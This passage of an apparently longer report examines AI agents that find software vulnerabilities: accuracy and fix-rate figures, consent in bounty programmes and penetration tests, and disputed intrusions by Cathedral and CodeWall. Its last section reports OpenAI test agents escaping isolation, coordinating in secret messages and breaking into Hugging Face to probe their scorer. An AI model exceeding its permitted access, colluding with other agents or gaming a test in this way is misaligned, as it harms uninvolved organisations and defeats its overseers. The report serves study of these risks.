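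Precision depends on who judges the findings. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that by 2 November 2026 the precision of its open-source programme had risen to 94.2% across 6,376 reviewed findings. Security firms working with Anthropic judge whether each bug is real, and they count it even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. They had reviewed about 17% of the 37,966 candidates, and they prioritise those that look most severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

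Maintainers' own assessments are less favourable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. VulnCheck's later review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck presents the curl reports as products of a scanner that leaves validation to maintainers, so they don't refute the 94.2% rate, but they suggest that it is a poor guide to findings no firm has checked.

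### Why benchmark scores do not settle the matter

A benchmark can measure recall because its organisers know which flaws they are looking for. But many benchmarks use published flaws, and a model may have been trained on the advisory or the fix. Galea Curmi and Wilde reduced this risk by choosing a codebase whose flaws were not public when they ran the scans, though the models may still have been trained on the code.

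Benchmarks also tend to narrow the search for the agent. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), each task names the type of flaw and the source files to review. *Ulysses* (2026) tested an agent on 25 web applications. The agent produced working exploits for four of them unaided and for ten when the researchers told it where the flaw was. Someone auditing a real program for unknown flaws cannot tell the agent where to look.

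Scores can also understate an agent's ability, since finding a real flaw other than the intended one normally counts as a failure. During the *SEC-bench Pro* runs, agents found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of them. The researchers noticed these flaws because they also ran each proof on the fully patched version of the program, where the intended flaw could no longer cause a crash. Lbath and colleagues treat benchmark results as supporting evidence and keep them out of their main map.

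### Harness or model?

To separate the harness's contribution from the model's, an experimenter has to hold one fixed and change the other. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, the AgentFlow paper, reports that changing only the harness can alter success rates several-fold on public agent benchmarks. This is good evidence that a bad harness can make a capable model perform poorly, but it doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model, since the comparison never changes the model.

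Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models in a minimal and a richer condition. In the minimal condition, the agent received a plain request to look for vulnerabilities in a file. In the richer condition, it received detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions call one another, made with the code analysis tool CodeQL. The researchers scored each flaw 5 if critical, 4 if high, 3 if medium and 2 if low, and added up the scores. Averaged over two runs, the richer condition raised the total by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model, by 36% for GLM-5.1 and by 20% for Composer-2.5. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, the total rose by 2%, within the variation between runs.

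This fits a common impression among practitioners that newer models need less guidance. Extra instructions and context added little to the number of flaws GPT-5.5 found, though it made fewer false reports with them. However, even the minimal condition ran inside DeepSec, which screens files and rechecks each finding, so the test does not show how GPT-5.5 would do with no harness. The test covered four models on about 150 files, which DeepSec selected from one codebase.

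In the EvoHunt experiment, agents wrote their own audit procedure, and the evolved procedure helped GPT-5.4 far more than GLM-5.1. This looks like the opposite result, but the two experiments agree if the benefit depends on how well a model already does at the particular task, since GPT-5.4 began far behind. On that reading, a harness mostly does what the model fails to do unprompted, and the model's general reputation doesn't predict how much the harness will help.

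In their main comparison, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran different models in the same harness. The frontier models made few false reports, but they were not the only ones to find many flaws. Some strong low-cost models got similar results at about a tenth of the price. With this harness, a better model seems to have reduced the time spent checking reports more than it increased the number of flaws found.

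A third kind of evidence comes from repeating a famous result with a weaker model. Niels Provos, writing for the internet registry APNIC, used commercially available models to look for a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that Anthropic had presented as a leading discovery of Mythos Preview. Provos had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. Running in a harness called IronCurtain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but could not prove it because the test environment could not start OpenBSD. Provos then worked directly with Claude Opus 4.6, guiding it by hand to a working proof.

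Provos argues that such capabilities come from the harness as well as from restricted models. The OpenBSD test supports this only weakly, because Provos pointed the agent at code he knew to be faulty and stepped in when it got stuck. In Lbath and colleagues' terms, the test was closer to validation at about A3 than to discovery at A4. Provos's later runs are better evidence. With improved instructions and record-keeping, IronCurtain found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, though at least one of the proofs still needed human guidance. One run used the same harness with the open-weight model GLM 5.1 and found an eighteen-year-old flaw in a library.

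The model still made a difference. GLM 5.1 needed more attempts than the Claude models to reach the same conclusion, so it used an average of 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) over five runs, compared with their roughly 10 million. A smaller model could not run the procedure. Provos concludes that a model's quality limits what a harness can get from it, but that inexpensive models now meet the minimum quality needed.

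These samples are all small. Galea Curmi and Wilde's study covers one codebase, and Provos's covers one historical flaw and a handful of projects. The results support the view that a good harness can make up for part of a model's weakness. Estimating how large that part is in general would require testing every combination of several harnesses and several models on many programs.

### More disclosures at the same pace

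If agents find flaws this well, public records should show some effect. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count nearly quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so the share due to AI is uncertain. Records that credit an AI system rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which is still under 3% of the total. This is a minimum, because most finders do not mention their tools. Several other changes are consistent with a larger role:

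- Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025 the yearly increase had never exceeded 1.3 times. Records from third parties rose 1.6 times. Owners have had access to their code all along, so something else must have changed.
- In 2025, 46% of records carried a critical or high rating. Between July and October 2026, 56% did.
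- Severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, though outside the Linux kernel the age of a bug is known for only 2 to 3% of records.
- People or groups with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits for finding flaws, up from 51% in 2025.

The rise may also reflect changes in record-keeping. Six issuers account for two thirds of it, and a flaw is counted only if someone chooses to create a record. The severity trend is also hard to attribute to AI, because the flaws in records that credit an AI system are about as severe as those in other records from the same issuers.

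The time from report to fix has hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix the flaws. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time for flaws that were fixed was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that is based on only 28 fixed flaws. Chrome's median for outside reports was 36 to 45 days in 2026, slightly less than the 50 days of 2020 to 2023. For outside reports that credit an AI system, it was 16 to 26 days.

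These medians include only flaws that have been fixed, so a growing number of ignored reports would not raise them. None of the advisories in the Zero Day Initiative sample credits an AI system, so the sample can show whether a surge of AI reports is delaying vendors' fixes for other flaws, but not how vendors handle the AI reports themselves.

The time from disclosure to attack has not shortened noticeably since 2022, judging by CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Among flaws added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were added on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Lbath and colleagues also cite estimates from the security company Mandiant that the average gap between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023. That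 drop came before language models were finding flaws in real software. In demonstrations, though, models have built exploits from public fixes within hours.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchanged attack times. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use these agents at scale, or may use them in ways that the catalogues do not record. The public data fit either explanation. The median attack time does not measure the number of attacks, so it would stay the same if attackers exploited twice as many flaws at the old speed. Investigators have confirmed that attackers use language-model agents, but no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to them. Maintainers fix only a small share of the flaws that outsiders report, which counts against a simple version of the first explanation.

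### Which reports lead to fixes

Lbath and colleagues compared how programmes deliver their reports to the owners of the code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, works as part of the owners' process. Google's Project Zero and Big Sleep send maintainers fewer, selected reports, as does FuzzingBrain. Programmes that send reports in bulk include syzbot, an automated system that tests the Linux kernel, and Patch the Planet, run by the security company Trail of Bits.

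| Route | Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own process | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Selected reports | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Bulk reports | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, checked by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
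| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| | XBOW on the bug bounty platform HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

The low share for bulk reports predates language models, since the syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023. Accurate reports may also go unfixed. The programmes on HackerOne judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports genuine, but by June 2025 they had fixed only 12% of all the reports it sent. Three vendors that scanned their own code shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate, which suggests that discovery helps most when the people who find a flaw can also fix it.

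However, the programmes differ in their targets, the severity of their findings and the age of their reports. Anthropic's figures are probably low partly because many of its reports are recent. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes 1,596 disclosed flaws as of 22 May. The total was 5,087 by 2 November, so about two thirds of the reports went out between those dates, and some maintainers had little time to act. The gap between Anthropic's two routes may reflect the value of an independent check, but the reports sent directly could also be newer or less severe.

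### 629 fixes or 217?

The table gives 629 fixes for Anthropic's programme (464 plus 165), while VulnCheck counts 217. Both numbers come from Anthropic's update of 2 November 2026, but from different parts of it. The table uses the dashboard, where "patched upstream" covers every reported flaw for which a fix has since appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, a public list in which Anthropic registers each finding in coded form and reveals the details later.

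Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, divides the ledger's 7,349 entries into 217 fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The fixed and reported entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the disclosures on the dashboard. Of the 629 patched flaws, the 412 that the ledger does not list as fixed must therefore nearly all be among the 4,866 it lists only as reported. The most likely reason is that, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the project and type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes, so a finding can have a patch for some time before the ledger lists it as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a comparison of the two sets of figures, also treats the 217 as a subset of the 629.

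The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and 2 November. Over the same period, the dashboard figure rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity quoted in September to 629. VulnCheck also divides the fixes by all 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6%, but most of those findings are candidates that no firm has reviewed and no maintainer has seen. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported.

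Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The growing number of duplicates therefore points to the problem Cloudflare had when merging its agents' reports. VulnCheck instead reads it as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits. VulnCheck's stronger objection is that the 94.2% rate does not exclude duplicates, so it can't be read as a share of new, distinct flaws. As Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has its own interest in the argument.

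The figures 217 and 629 exclude flaws that Anthropic's partners find and quietly fix in their own products. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified across Project Glasswing by October. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part.

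## How are these agents used in red teaming, and who gives permission?

Consent is simple when owners search their own code, since whoever wants the test is entitled to allow it. When the tester works for someone else, permission has to come from a document, and the agent has to stay within its terms. Four arrangements are common:

| Use | Who consents | Usual document | What it covers | Who has no say |
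|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning one's own code | The owner | An internal decision | Repositories and test copies | Authors of included libraries; the cloud host, if tests run on live servers |
| Commissioned penetration test | The client | A contract with rules of engagement | Listed systems, dates and methods | Cloud host, software suppliers, people whose data the client stores |
| Bug bounty | The organisation that runs the programme | A published policy | Listed systems, for anyone who follows the rules | Cloud host, software suppliers, people whose data the organisation stores |
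| Laboratory's test of its own model | The laboratory | An evaluation plan, sometimes with a contractor | A practice system | Anyone the agent can reach if isolation fails |

### Scanning one's own code

A company that scans its own repositories rarely needs more than approval from its head of security, but it seldom owns all the code in them. They typically include many open-source libraries, whose licences let anyone read and run a copy. They may also include code that a supplier provided in confidence, and sending that code to an outside model provider could breach that confidence, even if the test harms nobody.

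Open-source maintainers cannot stop others from searching their code for flaws, because anyone can examine a copy without permission. According to its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. The maintainers had not asked for these reports but still had to deal with them.

Testing software before its release avoids most of the other difficulties. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) announced that XBOW, which sells an autonomous testing agent, would focus on checking customers' software before changes go live. Waisman's reason is that the agent does the most good at that stage. Testing at that point also simplifies consent, because a pre-release copy normally has no outside users. But if developers have filled the copy with real customer records, a careless test can still expose those records.

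### Commissioned tests

Suppose an online shop hires a firm for a penetration test, an authorised attack that lasts for a fixed period. The contract usually comes with rules of engagement, which list the systems to test, the permitted hours and methods, and a person to call if something breaks. The shop can give permission only for its own website, though large hosting companies commonly let customers test the servers they rent, as long as the tests leave shared equipment alone. The shop's software suppliers typically haven't agreed to the test, and neither have the shoppers, whose addresses and orders the tester may see.

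If the tester uses an agent, the model's provider may also have to approve the work. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail to a successful applicant, says that Anthropic will no longer block penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work by default on the approved accounts. This approval covers the user and the kind of work but gives no permission to test anyone's systems, so the firm still needs the shop's signature.

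A human tester who finds an unfamiliar server can call the client to ask who owns it. An agent will stop to ask only if its harness makes it, so the people who set it up have to turn the contract's scope into limits that software can enforce.

### XBOW on HackerOne

A bug bounty replaces the signed contract with a public offer. Many organisations publish these offers on HackerOne, a platform that also receives the reports, but HackerOne doesn't grant permission. Under HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), any contract that arises from a programme's policy is only between the organisation and the researcher. Researchers agree to the policy when they submit a report, which is usually after they have finished testing.

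XBOW ran its agent on many of these programmes. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the agent worked without human input, and the staff review before submission was there to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. By June 2025 programmes had reached a verdict on 886 of about 1,060 reports, and the 72% that they judged genuine breaks down as

(130 + 303 + 208) / 886 ≈ 72%.

The organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as real, but mostly had not fixed them. Another 208 were duplicates of flaws already reported by others. So 433 of the 886 findings, or 49%, were both real and new. Programmes marked 209 other reports as informative and 36 as not applicable, which is hard to reconcile with XBOW's statement in the same post that programme owners confirmed every submission.

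XBOW explains that many of the informative reports went to programmes with restrictions, such as policies that exclude flaws in third-party products. In those cases the agent may have found a real flaw that the programme did not accept. An exclusion may mean only that the owner will not pay for such reports, so they do not show that XBOW tested without permission. The evidence is clearer in one other case, where a programme that did not allow "automatic scanners" removed XBOW. The company had used language models and some manual curation to read the policies, many of which are not machine-readable, and it evidently missed the ban.

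XBOW also built software to rank possible targets. This comes close to A5 on the scale of Lbath and colleagues, where the agent chooses its own targets, though the choice was limited to organisations that had invited testing. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks, which affected more than 2,000 hosts. An organisation that runs GlobalProtect can invite tests of its own installation, but a flaw in the product also concerns its maker and every other customer.

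Organisations that allow testing may not have agreed to everything XBOW uses it for. Waisman calls HackerOne "our live-fire range" and writes that XBOW will keep trying its most experimental capabilities there before using them in a customer's environment. XBOW also used records of the agent's runs to improve its models. An organisation with an open programme has accepted testing in return for reports, but it is less clear whether it has agreed to be tested by versions of an agent that the maker considers unready for paying customers.

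### What bounty platforms require of agents

HackerOne calls these agents "hackbots". In *Welcome, Hackbots*, Prins announced the platform's first principles for them, including a rule that they must not operate fully autonomously "yet". HackerOne's current *Code of Conduct* keeps the ban but drops the word "yet". A human expert must investigate and confirm every potential flaw before submitting it, and the operator is responsible for whatever the agent does. The agent must also stay within each programme's scope and its limits on automation and the number of requests.

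The rule requires a human to check the agent's findings before they are reported, but not to approve its actions on a live system. XBOW lets its agent test alone and reviews the reports afterwards, which seems to satisfy the rule. If an agent strays outside the scope or copies far too many records, a reviewer working this way will notice only after it has happened.

HackerOne also forbids unsafe testing, including taking more data than needed to show a flaw's impact. Its standard penalties for unsafe testing are milder than those for submitting low-quality or unverified reports on a large scale. Unsafe testing brings an educational notice the first time and a permanent ban only the sixth time. The reporting offence brings a final warning the first time and a permanent ban the third. HackerOne describes these penalties as minimums and can impose harsher ones.

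The platforms' concern about reports is understandable given the volume. Lee (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. HackerOne now verifies the identity of anyone who submits to a bounty programme, though programmes that pay nothing remain open to all. It requires human review before submission, but its own agents process close to half of the reports it receives, closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates.

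The queues at Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, grew by more than 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd can now suspend an account for 30 days after ten consecutive invalid reports from poorly checked automation. It also linked some offending accounts to security firms that were training AI systems on live targets. The firms apparently sent low-detail reports from several accounts and used the reviewers' verdicts to teach a model which findings were valid. Bugcrowd's terms forbid this, and the organisations under test probably had not agreed to it.

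Since 11 May 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have placed additional obligations on companies that take part in its programmes. These companies must identify themselves as companies, verify an account owner's identity every year, and get an organisation's written approval before publicising that they tested it. They also need permission to train models on material from the platform or to enter confidential details into third-party AI tools. The restriction on AI tools could be awkward for a company whose agent runs on another firm's model, because the agent may need to read such details to do its work.

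Few programmes expressly welcome automation. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the developers of a testing agent, sorted 590 programmes by searching their policies for terms such as "scanner":

| Policy on automated tools | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 131 | 22% |
| Discouraged or restricted | 198 | 34% |
| Not mentioned | 259 | 44% |
| Expressly allowed | 2 | 0.3% |

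A word search cannot show whether an owner who banned scanners years ago meant the ban to cover agents, though XBOW's removal suggests that at least one did. pwnkit argues that silence is not consent. This seems too strict, since HackerOne's code encourages the responsible use of AI tools to find vulnerabilities, and a programme whose policy is silent has added no restriction of its own. The argument is stronger against agents that generate heavy traffic, but the code already forbids such traffic. Some owners also forbid it themselves, as GitHub does in its *Rules of Engagement*, which prohibit large-scale vulnerability scanners.

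Even an operator who wants to stay in scope can have trouble finding out what the scope is. pwnkit found that 23 of 292 paying programmes listed no usable targets in HackerOne's machine-readable data and gave the scope only in the policy text. An agent would either skip these programmes out of caution or carelessly guess their scope. pwnkit's planned safeguard would compare the addresses in each report with the official list before submission. This would keep out-of-scope reports from reaching the organisation, but the agent may already have tested the wrong system by then.

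### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported in October 2026 that its agents, working under Anthropic's bounty programme, had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software, which Anthropic and many other firms use for administration and sales. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the researchers had earlier spent several days failing to breach Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours therefore do not include all of Cathedral's work.

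The most detailed account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Washington Post, which had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral says its agents reached data including meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirms access to a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. It says the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or the model weights. The two lists are compatible, since salary details would normally be in a human resources system. The companies disagree mainly about how much the access matters and whether Cathedral followed the rules.

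Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully complying with the bounty programme's rules and of not truthfully disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both could be right about the data. In its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it, and to avoid deliberately accessing the content of communications. A tester who deliberately opens two messages as proof has viewed very little but has still broken the second condition. Agents are especially likely to do this because they choose each step by reading what they have just retrieved. The accusation about disclosure is harder for outsiders to assess because it depends on records that the two companies hold.

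Cathedral's purpose may also matter. People familiar with the events said it wanted to highlight security problems at leading American AI developers. Under its policy, Anthropic presumes good faith when researchers test solely to find flaws and report them to Anthropic, and it asks them to tell no one else until it confirms in writing. Researchers who want publicity can still report a flaw properly, but they will find it harder to show that reporting was their sole purpose.

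*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access the same day. Anthropic also found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, and it disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed fixes. Detecting an intrusion is better than learning of it from the intruder, but "some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed, and the agents had already reached internal data when Anthropic cut them off.

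Cathedral considers the episode a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though the difficulty is common. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends that companies apply the same security expectations to their vendors as to themselves.

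Stamos's view seems the most reasonable of the three. Reaching salary data and internal messages is serious, and an attacker could use them to prepare another intrusion. But Cathedral did not reach the model weights, so its broader warning is an extrapolation. Cathedral also sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic has its reputation to defend.

### Can one company's bounty cover another company's product?

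Anthropic's policy covers testing of "Anthropic's systems" but does not define the phrase. It could mean every system that Anthropic uses, or only those it owns and operates. Whether the policy covers a supplier's product depends partly on where the product runs.

If Anthropic runs a copy of a supplier's product on its own machines, it can allow someone to attack that copy, subject to the supplier's licence. This is like testing Tally, the imaginary spreadsheet library, on one's own computer. If the supplier runs the product as an online service, the machines belong to the supplier, and many other customers may store their data there. Anthropic can let a researcher look at its own records in the service, but it has no authority to let anyone break through the barriers that the supplier maintains between customers. The news accounts do not establish which kind of product Cathedral's agents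 encountered, since a company can disable either kind while the supplier prepares a fix.

A customer is not the right party to authorise tests of a supplier's products, even though it has good reason to want them tested, because it needs to know whether the supplier is secure and real attackers will not respect the limits of a contract. The customer can ask the supplier to join the programme, obtain written permission for a particular test, or restrict researchers to a copy of the product on its own equipment. A bounty programme can also accept reports about suppliers' flaws without inviting anyone to search for them. Anthropic's policy provides for a discretionary $100 reward when a third party makes the fix. That clause shows that Anthropic expects such reports, but it does not give researchers permission to break into the third party's service.

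The disclosure rules are also hard to follow when a supplier is involved. Under HackerOne's code, a researcher who finds a flaw in a third-party component must make reasonable efforts to notify the component's owner before reporting it elsewhere, unless the programme's policy provides otherwise. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to third parties until it confirms in writing, but lets them report similar flaws in other organisations' services. Cathedral has kept its suppliers' names private and notified them, which allowed them to repair their products, but notifying a supplier after an intrusion does not amount to having permission for it.

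So Anthropic's bounty could cover only the parts of the route into its own systems that Anthropic had the right to open to testers. A promise by Anthropic not to sue would not bind the suppliers, and how much it would protect testers in court is a separate legal question.

### Does a published disclosure policy amount to consent?

Cathedral could at least point to a bounty programme that invited testing. CodeWall, a startup that sells continuous testing by AI agents, relied on a disclosure policy when its agent broke into Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consultancy McKinsey. According to CodeWall (2026), the agent found the weakness on 28 February 2026, the company wrote to McKinsey the next day, and McKinsey's security chief replied on 2 March. McKinsey confirmed to The Stack that a researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability in Lilli, which it fixed within hours. Its investigation found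 no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. CodeWall says the flaw exposed more than 46 million chat logs. This doesn't contradict McKinsey's finding, because an intruder can have access to records without opening them.

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, asked a model to identify well-known organisations that publish disclosure guidelines and meet a few other criteria, and the model chose McKinsey. Price argues that following McKinsey's policy "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". McKinsey's staff read and corrected CodeWall's blog post and agreed a publication date, and Price says they were friendly throughout.

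Others regarded the entry as unauthorised. Digital Today, summarising a report in The Register, wrote that the agent began its attack without permission to access McKinsey's assets, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* records the case as unauthorised access. McKinsey's statement refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party". Taken literally, the word "other" implies that CodeWall was unauthorised too, though a spokesperson may not have been thinking about authorisation when choosing the words.

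Price's argument is partly sound, but a disclosure policy authorises only what it covers. CodeAI, for example, permits testing only on targets listed in a separate document. Some organisations publish only an address for reports, which does not give anyone permission to look for vulnerabilities. CodeWall would therefore have to show that Lilli's live systems were in scope and that its agent stayed within the limits on exploitation and data access. The public statements by Price and McKinsey do not establish either point.

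CodeWall asked for safe harbour when it reported the flaw. That may have been a formality, but CodeWall would have had less need to ask if it already had clear permission. McKinsey's later cooperation does not show whether it had given permission, because an organisation has good reasons to work with someone who has just found a serious flaw, even if it would not have agreed to the test beforehand.

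CodeWall's method of choosing a target made this uncertainty more likely. The model searched for organisations with published policies, so having a policy helped qualify McKinsey as a target, but permission depends on what the policy says. Someone at CodeWall could have read the policy before the attack and, if it was unclear whether it covered Lilli, asked McKinsey. That would have taken far less effort than obtaining a signed contract and given McKinsey a chance to refuse.

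### A laboratory's test of its own model

An AI laboratory that tests whether its model can break into computers normally builds a practice system for the model to attack. The laboratory consents to the test, and an evaluation plan records what the model may do. If a contractor supplies the practice system, its agreement with the laboratory should also specify who keeps the system isolated from the internet. As long as the system stays isolated, nobody else needs to agree, because the model can reach only machines that belong to the laboratory or its contractor.

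If the separation between a test and outside companies' systems fails, those companies have no document to rely on. They have not signed a contract or published a policy for the test, and they usually do not know it is taking place. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's models had left such tests three times and broken into real companies, none of which had noticed before that week.

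## How did AI agents under test break into outside organisations?

In 2026, agents in several laboratories' hacking tests reached the internet and broke into the systems of organisations that were not involved in the tests.

### Why laboratories switch off safeguards

Laboratories test how well a model can hack before releasing it, to help decide which safeguards it will need. Released models usually run with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Left on during a hacking test, classifiers would block much of the exercise, and the score would reflect them more than the model's ability, so laboratories switch them off. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse, but kept their ordinary safety training.

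Isolation is essential in these tests because they instruct the model to attack something while the software that would normally stop an attack is off. That leaves the boundary of the practice system and the model's training to protect outsiders. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a practice machine. An agent that cannot get the flag there may start looking for it on other machines.

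### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI intended each agent to work without internet access or contact with agents on other tasks.

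On June 27, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

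By July 8, agents had reached the internet again by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran to supply its test machines with packages.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also gained administrator-level access to a connected group of servers, downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They altered one private repository, but the change never reached a released product. The Decoder, citing Hugging Face's analysis, reports roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

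Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and made it public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company did not know who was responsible, and it contacted the FBI. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face staff first tried to defend the company with a model from a leading US laboratory, but the model's guardrails hindered them, so they switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

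On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert about agents' activity inside the company. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and OpenAI told Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made a public statement on July 21.

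Hugging Face therefore learned who had attacked it nine days after the intrusion began and 23 days after the June warning. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much this mattered. Stopping the run on June 27 might not have been enough, since agents got out again within about a day of the restart in July. A full investigation in June would have had a better chance, because it could have shown that the agents were working together and looking for a way out.

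Agents also used login details that were already public to enter four accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI, they used two of these accounts in the attack on Hugging Face and only read data in the other two. The two used in the attack were probably an account at an unnamed storage service and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, both of which the technical report describes. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. JFrog, which makes the package software, had to repair several new flaws.

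### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents with unsolvable tasks seem to have been the main source of trouble. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

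METR's investigators concluded that the agents who broke into another company were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Most of the agents already had the right flag through a shortcut, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

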